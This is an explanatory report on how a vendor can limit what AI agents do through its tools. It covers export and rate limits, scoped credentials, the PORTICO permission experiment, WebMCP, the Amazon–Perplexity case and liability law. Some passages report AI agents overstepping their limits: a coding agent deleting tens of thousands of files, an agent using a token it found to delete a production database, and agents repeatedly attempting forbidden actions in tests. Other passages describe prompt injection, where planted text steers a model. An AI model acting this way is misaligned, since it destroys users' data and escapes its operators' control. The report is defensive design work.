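When a customer does win a card dispute, the seller often pays. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes the seller and its payment company responsible for refunds and disputed charges. If the bookkeeper's bank accepted her complaint about the $532 basket, Larkfield could lose the money even though it delivered what the agent ordered. Sellers can usually shift fraud losses to the card's bank by using 3-D Secure, an extra check of the buyer's identity, but Worldpay's version of the single-purchase token doesn't support it.

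The companies behind the agents have promised little. Mastercard told Sataua that agent purchases would have the same protections as other card purchases. When asked who would be responsible if an agent went outside its instructions, Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent but did not say who. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear such losses. The proposal would give providers a strong reason to prevent mistakes, but it could also tempt buyers who regret a purchase to blame the agent.

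Signed records would help test such a claim, though AP2 leaves dispute handling to others. Without such records, PYMNTS points out, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. For each payment, Billwright should keep the agent's request, the exact text the bookkeeper saw, and the time she approved it.

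## How much data should an agent be able to take, and how fast should it be able to act?

Spending caps limit how much money an agent can lose. Billwright also has to decide how many records an agent may copy, change or delete, and how quickly.

### Why bulk export is a separate decision

Bulk export means taking all or a large part of a collection of records out of a vendor's system. Vendors need to decide on it separately from read access because a full set can do harm even when each record is fairly harmless. One invoice shows that Harbour Café pays the studio $1,200 a month, but all the studio's invoices together would show a competitor every client, what each one pays and which ones pay late.

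The vendor also can't control data copied out of its system. If an employee leaves the studio, Billwright can end her access within seconds, but it can't delete a file that her agent saved elsewhere last week. Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, warns in *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) that bulk downloads can undermine access controls such as membership of private channels. A search index built from an old download might still show a private discussion to someone who has since left the channel.

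An agent can still export data in bulk even if Billwright leaves `export_clients` off the server. `list_invoices` returns 50 invoices per call, so an agent can collect 50,000 with 1,000 calls, each of which looks like ordinary reading. Billwright therefore has to limit the total number of invoices an agent can retrieve as well as the number returned per call.

Limits on volume don't protect data when one record is enough to do damage. The attack on Supabase's server, for example, needed to read only a small table of access tokens. Billwright should keep secrets like these out of its tools' answers altogether.

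### Smaller answers

The simplest control is a cap on rows per call. Slack's *conversations.history method*, which reads the messages in a channel, returns 100 by default and normally at most 999. But it also returns a cursor, a marker that lets the app fetch the next page, so the app can still read the entire channel.

Field limits control how much of each record the agent sees. Billwright could return only the last four digits of a client's bank account number, which would be enough for the bookkeeper to recognise the account but of little use to a thief. The model shouldn't be able to request the full number, because an attacker could plant text instructing it to do so.

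Fixed queries, like Salesforce's Named Queries or Billwright's `list_late_payers`, go further by setting in advance which records and fields the agent gets. They still need care if the model supplies an input. For example, a `get_client` tool returns one client at a time, but if client numbers run from 1 to 50,000, an agent can try them all. Long random identifiers would limit the agent to clients it had already found through another tool.

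Often the user doesn't need records at all. Anthropic tells vendors listed in its directory not to return a full database dump when someone asks for a summary. If the bookkeeper wants to know how much the studio is owed, a `total_overdue` tool can return "$14,300 across 11 invoices" without naming anyone.

Summaries can still reveal individual records if the agent can choose which records they cover. Suppose a sales contractor's agent is allowed to see totals but not what any one client owes. It asks for the total owed by all clients, $14,300, and then for the total without Harbour Café, $13,100. The difference, $1,200, is Harbour Café's debt. Billwright could prevent this by offering only fixed groups, such as totals by month, and refusing any total that covers fewer than five clients.

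### Sending the export to the owner

Sometimes the studio needs all its data, for example when its accountant prepares the annual accounts. Billwright could then let the agent request an export without receiving it. The agent calls `request_export`, and Billwright prepares the file and notifies the studio's owner, who logs in to the website to download it. The agent receives only a confirmation that the export is on its way.

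The data never enters the model's context, so planted text can't make the model pass it on. This is also cheaper, because the model doesn't have to process 5 million tokens to produce a file of 50,000 records, assuming 100 tokens per record.

The tool shouldn't accept a delivery address, since an attacker could supply his own. The notification also shouldn't contain a link that works without a login, because the agent may be able to read the owner's email. The main drawback is that the agent can't analyse the exported data, so Billwright still needs good summaries.

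### How a rate limit works

A rate limit controls how often a caller can use a function. A common design is the token bucket, an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. These tokens are counters unrelated to access tokens, so "credits" is a clearer name. Suppose the bucket holds 100 credits and starts full. Each call uses one credit, and the server adds 50 a minute until the bucket is full. An agent can make 100 calls at once, but after that it can average only 50 a minute.

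When the bucket is empty, the server refuses the call. Slack's *Rate limits* describes the usual response, a 429 error ("Too Many Requests") that includes the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

If the calls themselves take no time, the minimum time for a large job is:

minutes = (calls − bucket size) ÷ credits added per minute

The table applies this to 50,000 records under two settings.

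| Task | Calls | Loose: 100 credits, 50 added per minute | Strict: 10 credits, 5 added per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export 100 records per call | 500 | 8 minutes | 98 minutes |
| Delete 20 records per call | 2,500 | 48 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Delete 1 record per call | 50,000 | 16.6 hours | 6.9 days |
| Delete every record that matches a filter | 1 | Immediate | Immediate |

Even the strict setting only slows the agent down. An agent that starts an export at midnight will finish before the bookkeeper arrives in the morning. The delay helps only if someone learns about the export in time to stop it, so Billwright should alert the owner when an agent reads far more than usual.

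Neither setting slows the single filtered deletion in the last row, because the bucket counts it as one call. A limit on requests protects Billwright's servers from overload, but it doesn't limit how much damage each request can do.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer who lost files to Claude Code in September put the loss at 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. He has since deleted the Reddit post in which he gave these figures. At the speed he reported, an agent would go through 50,000 records in 107 seconds. No vendor's rate limit applied on his computer, and even a limit on commands might not have helped, since one command can delete a whole folder.

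### Counting records instead of requests

Billwright can fix this by basing the limit on what a call affects. Suppose the studio's bucket for deletions holds 40 credits and refills at 40 a day, and each deleted invoice uses one credit. Deleting 50,000 invoices would take more than three years. A single call to delete them all would fail immediately, because it would need more credits than the bucket can hold.

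The server has to count the matching invoices before it deletes any, which Billwright's preview tool already does. It should also check the balance and deduct the credits in one step. Otherwise, two calls arriving together could both spend the same 40 credits.

This limit wouldn't prevent the mistake with the 60 March invoices, but it would stop the agent after 40, leaving the bookkeeper 40 invoices to restore instead of 60 or 50,000. The refusal would also give the bookkeeper a reason to look at what the agent was doing.

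Vendors should set each limit in a unit that reflects the harm it is meant to prevent. Billwright could limit refunds by dollar amount, reminders by the number of clients contacted, and exports by the number of records. Some vendors already limit volume. In an overview published in May, SAP (2026), which makes business management software, lists quotas on data entering and leaving its systems as well as limits on requests.

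Billwright should also keep one count of calls for the studio's whole account, covering every tool and every credential. Slack generally counts each app's calls separately for each workspace (a customer's area of Slack) and each function, so an app that reaches the limit on one function can keep calling the others. If Billwright did this, an agent could use up its allowance for `list_invoices` and then fetch the same invoices through a search tool.

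A single limit won't suit every customer. A cap of 1,000 clients' contact details a day would protect most of the records at a firm with 50,000 clients, but a studio with 80 clients could lose all its records. Billwright could instead set the cap at 1,000 or a tenth of the customer's clients, whichever is lower. The studio's agent could then retrieve eight clients' contact details a day. That should be enough for ordinary questions, since `send_reminder` looks up addresses without showing them to the model.

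### Slack's limits on message export

On May 29, 2025, Slack sharply reduced how fast some apps can copy messages. Commercially distributed apps that aren't listed in the Slack Marketplace, Slack's directory of reviewed apps, can now make only one request a minute to the function that reads a channel and one a minute to the function that reads the replies in a thread. Each request returns at most 15 messages.

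Apps in Slack's Marketplace, and apps that customers build for their own use, can still make at least 50 requests a minute, each returning up to about 1,000 messages. They can copy 50,000 messages from a channel in about a minute, while an unlisted app would need about 56 hours. By limiting both the number of requests and the size of each response, Slack has in effect limited unlisted apps to 21,600 messages a day from each function. Over time, an unlisted app could still copy a small company's whole history.

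The limits apply to new apps and new installations. Slack planned to extend them to existing installations on September 2, 2025, postponed this to March 3, 2026, and then dropped the plan. An unlisted app that a customer installed before the change therefore keeps the old limits.

A Marketplace listing is free, but it has become harder to get. Since July 2026, Slack (2026) has required an app to have at least 10 installations on active workspaces throughout its review. A new company may therefore have to sign up 10 customers while its app can read only 15 messages a minute.

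Slack offers search as an alternative to export. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, an app can search messages and files on a user's behalf and receives only results that the user is allowed to see. It can give these results to a language model, but it must not store them, train a model on them or collect data unrelated to users' questions. Unlisted commercial apps can't use the search.

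Slack enforces part of this with a technical control. An app that searches with its own credential must include a code that it receives when a user sends it a message, so it can't start searching unprompted. An app that searches with a user's credential doesn't need this code, so the ban on unrelated collection depends mostly on the contract and on Slack noticing a breach.

### Security or competition?

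Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) presents the new limits as protection against bulk copying by unvetted apps, which is a sensible concern. Before listing an app, Slack reviews its security and checks whether the permissions it requests fit what it does. An unlisted app has had neither check, yet it might hold a credential that can read years of private conversations.

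Slack also changed its terms of service when it introduced the rate limits. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) explains that the new terms prohibit bulk export and lasting copies, and says many in the industry believe Salesforce wants an advantage for its own AI products. The changes affected Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a business's applications. Glean told customers they could no longer add Slack data to their Glean index, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025).

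The security explanation fits the rate limits fairly well, although the exemption for existing installations weakens it, since installing an unvetted app before May 29 doesn't make it safer. The ban on lasting copies is harder to explain by a lack of vetting, because the new terms also apply to apps that have passed Slack's review. Stale copies are a risk, but Slack could have let reviewed apps keep an index if they promptly updated its permissions and removed deleted content. Salesforce probably had both motives.

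National Law Review also warned that customers would have to redesign internal AI systems built on Slack archives. Slack (2025) clarified in October that its rules on distribution and the search function apply only to other companies' apps. A customer with its own developers therefore has much more freedom than one that buys a finished product.

Other vendors have since set limits aimed at agents. In April 2026, SAP (2026) prohibited both large-scale data extraction and the use of its programming interfaces by AI systems that choose their own sequences of calls, except through routes it endorses. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* reports that SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, defended slowing down callers that send millions of requests as a way to prevent performance problems. Preventing performance problems is a good reason to limit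 heavy use, but it doesn't explain why an agent making ten calls needs different rules from a script making the same number.

In May, Google's *Agent tools and security updates for Workspace developers* (2026) gave "unintended large-scale data egress" as one reason for introducing usage tiers. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that outside agents will have to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and its other office applications from February 1, 2027. Each developer's project can make up to 5,000 free requests a day to each application. From April, heavier users will pay $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests.

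A price is a weak safety measure. At the highest rate, 50,000 requests would cost $25, which wouldn't deter someone stealing a company's email. Google's servers will also require the user's confirmation before an agent sends email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits. Those checks should prevent more harm than the price does, but Parekh doesn't mention one for bulk reading.

One test of such rules is whether the vendor's own agents have to follow them. Google says its agents will, but some customers worry that those agents will eventually get special access. Fees give vendors another motive for controlling outside agents. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* describes Salesforce's plan to make companies register outside agents as a step towards charging for them.

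### What limits cost customers

Strict limits can stop useful products from working. After Slack's change, the AI company Dust temporarily stopped importing Slack data for new customers and began splitting its app in two to meet the new requirements. Search only partly replaces a full copy of the data. It can find what a colleague said about a project last week, but it is poorly suited to working out which complaints have become more common over two years.

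Limits can also make it harder for customers to leave. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires most cloud services to let customers take their data to another provider. *ECCO should scrutinise SAP* (2026), by CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, argues that SAP's policy could lock customers in and may conflict with the Act. No regulator has yet made that finding.

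Celonis, which analyses companies' records to show how their work gets done, is suing SAP in the United States. It accuses SAP of blocking access to data to favour its own competing product. In October 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the antitrust claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *SAP Must Face Celonis Antitrust Claims Over Software in US Court* (2025). Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau say in *Cracks in the Data Door* that the ruling could open the way for similar cases against other dominant vendors. Celonis still has to prove its claims, but a large vendor should be ready to show that a limit addresses a specific risk and that customers have another practical way to get their data.

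A full export delivered to the owner is probably enough for a customer who wants to switch, but it goes out of date too quickly for a search index or regular analysis. Billwright could also let the owner set up a continuing export to storage that the studio controls. After the first copy, it would send only changes, including deletions. The studio's agent could then analyse the copy without calling Billwright thousands of times, although the studio would have to secure that copy.

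Some large jobs have to happen in Billwright itself. If the studio needs to correct a tax code on 4,000 old invoices, an agent limited to 40 changes a day would need 100 days. The owner should be able to raise the limit on Billwright's website for that one field, for 4,000 invoices and for one day, after which the normal limit returns. The agent can ask for the increase but shouldn't have a tool that grants it.

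## Does withholding a function work if the agent can reach it another way?

An agent that has no tool for raising its own limits can't raise them through Billwright's MCP server. But if it has the owner's password, it may be able to log in to the website and raise them there. Similarly, an agent might still reach any other function a vendor leaves out of its MCP server through the API, the command-line program, the website or a server that someone else wrote.

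Outside developers often give agents access to a function before the vendor or the AI companies do. Stein dates an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar to December 5, 2024, within weeks of the protocol's release. Anthropic added its own Calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Unofficial servers have also become easier to write. Stein detected help from AI coding agents in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

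An unofficial server typically calls the vendor's API with a key the user supplies. Its author decides what each tool accepts, how to label it and whether to offer a preview, so Billwright's tool design doesn't protect the server's users. Only the controls in the API itself, such as the undo window, still apply.

### What withholding still achieves

Withholding a function can reduce accidents, because an agent that misreads its task will often make the mistake with the tools it was given. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides some evidence from coding agents. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model, attempted 17 tasks five times each, with forbidden files and actions left accessible as lures.

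With full access, the agent did something forbidden in every run. With a fixed list of permitted tools and some file restrictions, it still did so in 82% of runs, but the average damage score, a weighted count of the sensitive resources it reached or changed, fell by more than half, from 6.65 to 2.73. The lures probably make both violation rates much higher than they would be in ordinary work.

Hiding options doesn't reliably stop a model from trying to use them. In one set of tests, an agent made 84 forbidden requests with a broad menu and 67 with a narrower one. In another set, forbidden requests rose from 39 with the broad menu to 48 with the narrower one. None of these requests took effect, because separate software checked and refused each one.

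A vendor can block an action on every route only if the agent's credential doesn't permit it. Suppose Billwright leaves `cancel_invoice` off its MCP server, but the studio's agent has a key that works on both the server and the API. The agent can still cancel invoices through the API if the key permits it.

| Route | If the agent's key permits cancelling | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Billwright's MCP server | No such tool | No such tool |
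| API or command line, with the agent's key | Invoice cancelled | Refused |
| Unofficial server, with the agent's key | Invoice cancelled | Refused |
| Unofficial server, with a full-access key | Invoice cancelled | Invoice cancelled |
| Website, with the bookkeeper's login | Invoice cancelled | Invoice cancelled |

Narrowing the key also protects against unofficial servers that nobody has written yet, because Billwright checks the key in code that all these routes share. An administrator's deny rule that covers only MCP calls wouldn't protect against them.

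In the last two rows, the agent has a second, more powerful credential. Billwright can't remove cancellation from the bookkeeper's login, since she needs it, but it can require her to confirm high-risk actions on the website with a passkey on her phone. A code sent by email would be weaker, because the agent may be able to read her email.

Vendors can also issue a token that works only on the MCP server, as Asana does. An agent with no other credential can then do only what the published tools allow, so leaving a function out of those tools withholds it.

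### Short-lived credentials

Abdelwahab describes how Railway's hosted MCP server avoids leaving a long-lived token in a file, which is where the PocketOS agent found one. The server accepts only short-lived tokens, and the customer chooses on a consent screen at login which workspaces and projects the agent can use.

If an access token expires after an hour, an agent that finds it a month later can't use it. The expiry doesn't protect against an agent that is already using the token, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. Many hosts also hold a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again, so a connection can last for months even though each access token lasts an hour. Billwright should put an end date on the consent itself and let the owner cancel it at any time.

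The consent screen also has to offer the right choices. The choices Abdelwahab describes limit where the agent can work, while the server's tool list determines what it can do there. One of Railway's tools deletes backups, so he overstates the case when he says an agent can't "go rogue" because Railway has defined the tools in advance. Billwright's screen could list actions in plain words, such as "send reminders" and "cancel invoices", with only reading selected by default.

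Old keys remain a risk after a vendor introduces a safer login. Billwright should show the owner every active key and when it was last used, and it should block idle keys, as Stripe may do with keys that can move money.

### A separate identity for the agent

An agent that uses the bookkeeper's login gets all her permissions, and Billwright logs its actions under her name. If the agent has its own account, the studio can give it fewer permissions and shut it off without locking her out. Billwright can also apply stricter limits to it, and investigators can tell whether she or the agent cancelled an invoice.

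A separate account can create a new problem if several employees share the agent. Suppose the agent can read clients' bank details because the bookkeeper needs them. An intern who isn't allowed to see those details could ask the agent for them. Billwright should therefore allow each call only if both the agent and the person asking have permission to make it, so the token has to identify both.

### Authority that ends with the task

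An agent may need a permission for ten minutes but keep it all day. Santos-Grueiro calls the leftover permission "lingering authority" and proposes a system called PORTICO to remove it. PORTICO sits between a coding agent and its tools. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and then carry the change over to a second:

1. Before the agent starts, someone writes a contract that lists the files it can use at first, the files it can request later and those it must never touch.
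2. When the agent asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the request against the contract. It ignores the agent's explanation of why it needs the file.
3. PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary reference that permits particular actions on that file.
4. When the relevant tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the agent can't end or extend the permission by claiming that it has finished.
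5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. The agent completed its task in all ten runs with each version. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reread a file after the permission had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. In six scripted tests of writing to files, PORTICO blocked every change attempted after that point, and the other version allowed every one.

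These results mostly confirm that PORTICO works as designed, since the other version had no way to cancel a permission. They don't show how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission in ordinary work. In 14 tasks on real open-source projects, each run once, the agent did nothing forbidden even with full access.

The restrictions also made the agent less useful. On tasks that could require extra files, it succeeded in 161 of 185 runs (87%) with PORTICO, compared with 180 of 185 (97%) with a fixed list of permitted tools. When it couldn't request extra access, its success rate fell to 21%. Some contracts ended a permission too early. Somebody also has to write each contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. PORTICO can't control actions that bypass it, so an agent with another route could still take the forbidden action.

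A vendor usually can't tell when an agent's task has ended, because the conversation takes place in the host application. Billwright can instead tie a permission to things it can observe. If the bookkeeper approves a list of 12 duplicate invoices, Billwright could let the agent cancel only those 12, and only until that evening.

### WebMCP and agents in the browser

An agent that uses a website through the screen has to work out what each button does. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets the website offer the agent tools instead. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* describes these tools as JavaScript functions with descriptions and defined inputs, much like those on an MCP server. They run inside the web page, so the user and the agent can work on the same page. According to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026), this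 means the agent doesn't have to read the screen, which is resource-intensive, or interpret the page's code, which is unreliable.

Microsoft and Google engineers edit the WebMCP proposal. In June 2026, Google opened a trial in Chrome 149 that lets developers use WebMCP on live sites (Google, 2026). freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026) still called the technology experimental in September, when Chrome's trial was due to run through version 156. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page gave November 17, 2026 as the end date for registration-based testing in Edge. Firefox and Safari had not committed to supporting WebMCP by late August, according to Tiwari's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026).

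WebMCP makes it easy to connect an agent because the user has already logged in. A history by the W3C Community Group traces part of the idea to a developer named Nahas, who realised that the browser's existing login could solve authentication. But the agent can then do anything that login permits, a risk that Google (2026) notes also exists without WebMCP.

If Billwright offered `list_late_payers` through WebMCP but left out `cancel_invoice`, an agent could still click the "Cancel" button on the page. WebMCP can steer an agent towards safer functions, but the site still needs its own checks on risky ones.

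WebMCP adds a useful label, `untrustedContentHint`, which has no equivalent among MCP's four risk labels. Google (2026) advises developers to set it on tools that return text from users or outside sources. Billwright could set it on a tool that returns clients' comments, so that the browser's agent treats the comments more cautiously.

### Can a website refuse agents?

Some vendors want to keep outside agents off their websites altogether. Amazon has been trying to keep out Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional agent that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction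 that would have barred the agent while the case continued, but an appeals court put the order on hold and overturned it on August 4.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law at issue. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

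The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether a company could control an agent enough to be the one gaining access. Courts might therefore treat an agent differently if it runs on the AI company's own computers, because those computers would connect to the website. The court also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. MLex (2026) quotes Amazon's argument that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against harm from agents. The digital-rights group EFF supports the ruling because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on September 10.

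Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use those credentials but can't see them.

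A site can block or limit an agent only if it can recognise the agent. Much of the dispute with Perplexity concerns the user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed when its agent was active. Asking agents to identify themselves is reasonable, because a site could then require approval for a large order without blocking every search. But a company with a competing product may block agents that identify themselves. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and it also complains that Muse bypasses its personalised recommendations, which is more a commercial objection than a safety one.

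The ruling gives vendors good reason not to rely on hacking law to keep a user's agent away from a function. Billwright can put rules for agents in its contract with the studio, but they won't stop a mistaken call as it happens.

### Is a safe official route better than none?

Abdelwahab argues that agents should use routes designed for them instead of a raw API and a token left in a file. This argument is most persuasive for functions that customers already want agents to use. If Billwright doesn't let agents cancel, a bookkeeper may give the agent her password, which lets it do everything she can. A tool that prepares a cancellation for her approval would be safer.

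An official tool also attracts customers who would never have installed an unofficial server. Suppose agents for 200 customers cancel invoices by other routes, and mistakes cost each customer $10 per month, $2,000 in total. Billwright then publishes a tool that cuts the cost to $1 per customer, and 150 of the 200 switch. Total losses fall to $650 per month. But if more than 1,350 new customers start using the tool, total losses will exceed $2,000.

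Even then, the tool might still be worth offering, since the new customers also save time. Billwright should compare those savings with the extra losses, and check that existing users are giving up their old keys. The case for an official `create_api_key` tool is much weaker. Few customers need an agent to create keys, so the tool would replace little unsafe use while letting many more agents create credentials.

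## Who is responsible when an exposed function does harm?

Billwright may decide that customers' savings outweigh their extra losses, but a customer whose invoices an agent has deleted will still want someone to pay. A loss stays with whoever suffers it, usually the customer who connected the agent, unless a contract or a law shifts it to someone else.

### Contracts usually protect the vendor

Business software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months and refuse to cover lost profits. Suppose the studio pays Billwright $40 a month and its agent cancels the 60 valid March invoices that look like duplicates. At $400 each, the loss is $24,000. Under such a cap, the studio could recover at most $480, even if Billwright had designed the tool badly.

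Some cap is reasonable, since Billwright couldn't charge $40 a month if it had to insure every customer's books. But it could offer a higher cap for failures it fully controls. For example, it could promise up to $25,000 if it can't restore a deleted invoice within the 30 days it advertises.

A vendor takes on more risk when it lists its tools in a directory. Anthropic's current Software Directory Terms require developers to promise that their software complies with the law and with the directory's policy. Developers must also indemnify Anthropic, which means covering any claims or losses related to the software or "users' interactions with it". An earlier version, written only for MCP servers, already contained the indemnity. The current version also covers other software and adds the promise about the directory's policy.

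The terms make no exception for mistakes by Anthropic's own model. If Claude picks the wrong invoice and one of the studio's clients sues Anthropic, Billwright might have to pay, even though its tool executed the call correctly. Anthropic couldn't count on that payment, because courts often read indemnities narrowly when the protected company was careless.

Anthropic may test listed software but has no duty to monitor it, and it can remove a listing at any time without owing the developer anything. Developers must accept reports of security flaws and investigate them with reasonable care, which is fair because they control their own code. The indemnity would be fairer if it covered only harm from the developer's code, labels and security, but a small vendor is unlikely to negotiate that change.

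### The EU's new product liability rules

Some laws override these contracts. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, so Billwright counts as a manufacturer.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and rules from 1985 still apply to older ones. But an update can make an older product count as new if it changes what the product does in a way its maker hadn't foreseen and makes it more dangerous. An update that gives agents a tool for deleting records might meet that test.

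Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for some losses. The table assumes that a software defect caused each loss.

| What the agent's call does | Claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes the studio's invoices | No, because the studio is a company |
| Deletes a freelancer's client list | No, because she uses the data for work |
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Yes |
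| Deletes photos that the family can restore for free | Probably not, because the family has lost nothing of value |
| Leaks a client's bank details | No, though data-protection law may help |
| Sends a person's money to a thief | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Work data is excluded even if the owner also uses it privately. PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its database, and Billwright's customers will rarely be able to claim either. A company that stores family photos is much more exposed to claims.

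Where the Directive does apply, a vendor has few ways to avoid liability. It can't limit by contract what it owes the injured person, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. Courts must also consider how a product might be affected by other products that people can be expected to connect to it, so a vendor that publishes tools for agents can hardly claim that it didn't expect agents to connect.

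A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect, although the injured person's own carelessness can. Someone whose photos are deleted because a hacker planted an instruction could still claim full compensation if the court considers the software defective for letting that happen. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely, and the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

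An AI company may also be liable for a server that someone else wrote. Manufacturers are responsible for defective components that they integrate or authorise others to integrate. They aren't liable merely for making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. But a company that sells a television as including a video app is liable for defects in the app alongside the app's maker, even if the buyer has to download it separately. A company whose assistant lets users enter any server's address is therefore probably not liable for those servers, but it may be liable for a connector that it advertises as a feature of the assistant.

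The Directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A user harmed by a hobbyist's unofficial server would therefore have to seek compensation some other way.

### Secure by default

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

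One of the later duties is to sell products with "a secure by default configuration". The text reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise, but only for tailor-made products, so Billwright couldn't rely on this exception for standard software.

The Act covers software that customers install and the online processing that the software needs to work. It would probably cover Billwright's command-line program and the part of the API that the program depends on. It generally wouldn't cover a service that people use only through a website.

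The duty is worded too broadly to settle whether a key that can delete everything is a secure default. Such a key would be hard to defend if narrower ones would work for most customers. Vendors that issue full-access keys by default should therefore change that default in the year before the duty applies.

### American law was written for people dealing with machines

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis publishes, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the studio's agent orders two scanners from Larkfield's automated shop, the studio may have to pay for both.

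Section 10 of the model law, in the version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, and she can't keep what she received. Suppose one of the studio's clients pays through an automated assistant on Billwright's site and types $1,200 instead of $120. If the assistant takes the money without letting him check the amount, he can probably get it back.

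The rule helps the studio much less in the scanner case, because the studio isn't an individual and its own agent made the error. The drafters evidently imagined a person making a mistake on a company's automated system, but now the buyer may have the software agent.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* also covers parties who have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows it, that party can undo an error that the procedure would have caught. For example, the studio could agree with Larkfield that orders above $300 need email confirmation. If Larkfield skipped this step, the studio would have an argument for cancelling the order. But the section only covers errors that occur "in a transmission", and a court might decide that a model's bad choice isn't one.

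Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law), passed as AB 316, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The section bars an AI company from blaming its model for deleting the studio's invoices, but it doesn't make anyone liable. The company can still blame Billwright for issuing a full-access key, and Billwright can still blame the AI company or the studio. If Billwright's server contains no AI, the ban may not apply to Billwright.

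Under California's general negligence rule, which still applies, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person was also careless (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*). Negligence cases usually depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses UK law, notes that this makes users hard to sue, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt. It predicts that users' liability will grow as the risks become better known.

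The same reasoning applies to vendors. After the publicity about PocketOS, a hosting company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an agent deleting a live database. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may take an AI's unexpected behaviour as a sign that the company's safeguards were inadequate. But Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the possibility that agents will harm outsiders even when everyone takes reasonable care. In that case, a negligence rule would leave the victim without compensation.

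### No ruling yet on an agent's damage

No court appears to have decided who pays when an agent does damage through a vendor's tool. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) likewise finds no established legal doctrine for failures by autonomous agents. The paper describes two claims that people might bring against the companies that develop these agents. One is that the product's design was defective, and the other is that the company should give up profits it made unjustly at others' expense.

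In the closest ruling, a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. A company that tells customers to "review the agent's work" might fare no better, but the ruling concerned statements rather than actions, and other courts may treat a deleted database quite differently from a false statement.

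American regulators also seem unwilling to let companies blame their software. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

### How official guidance could become a legal standard

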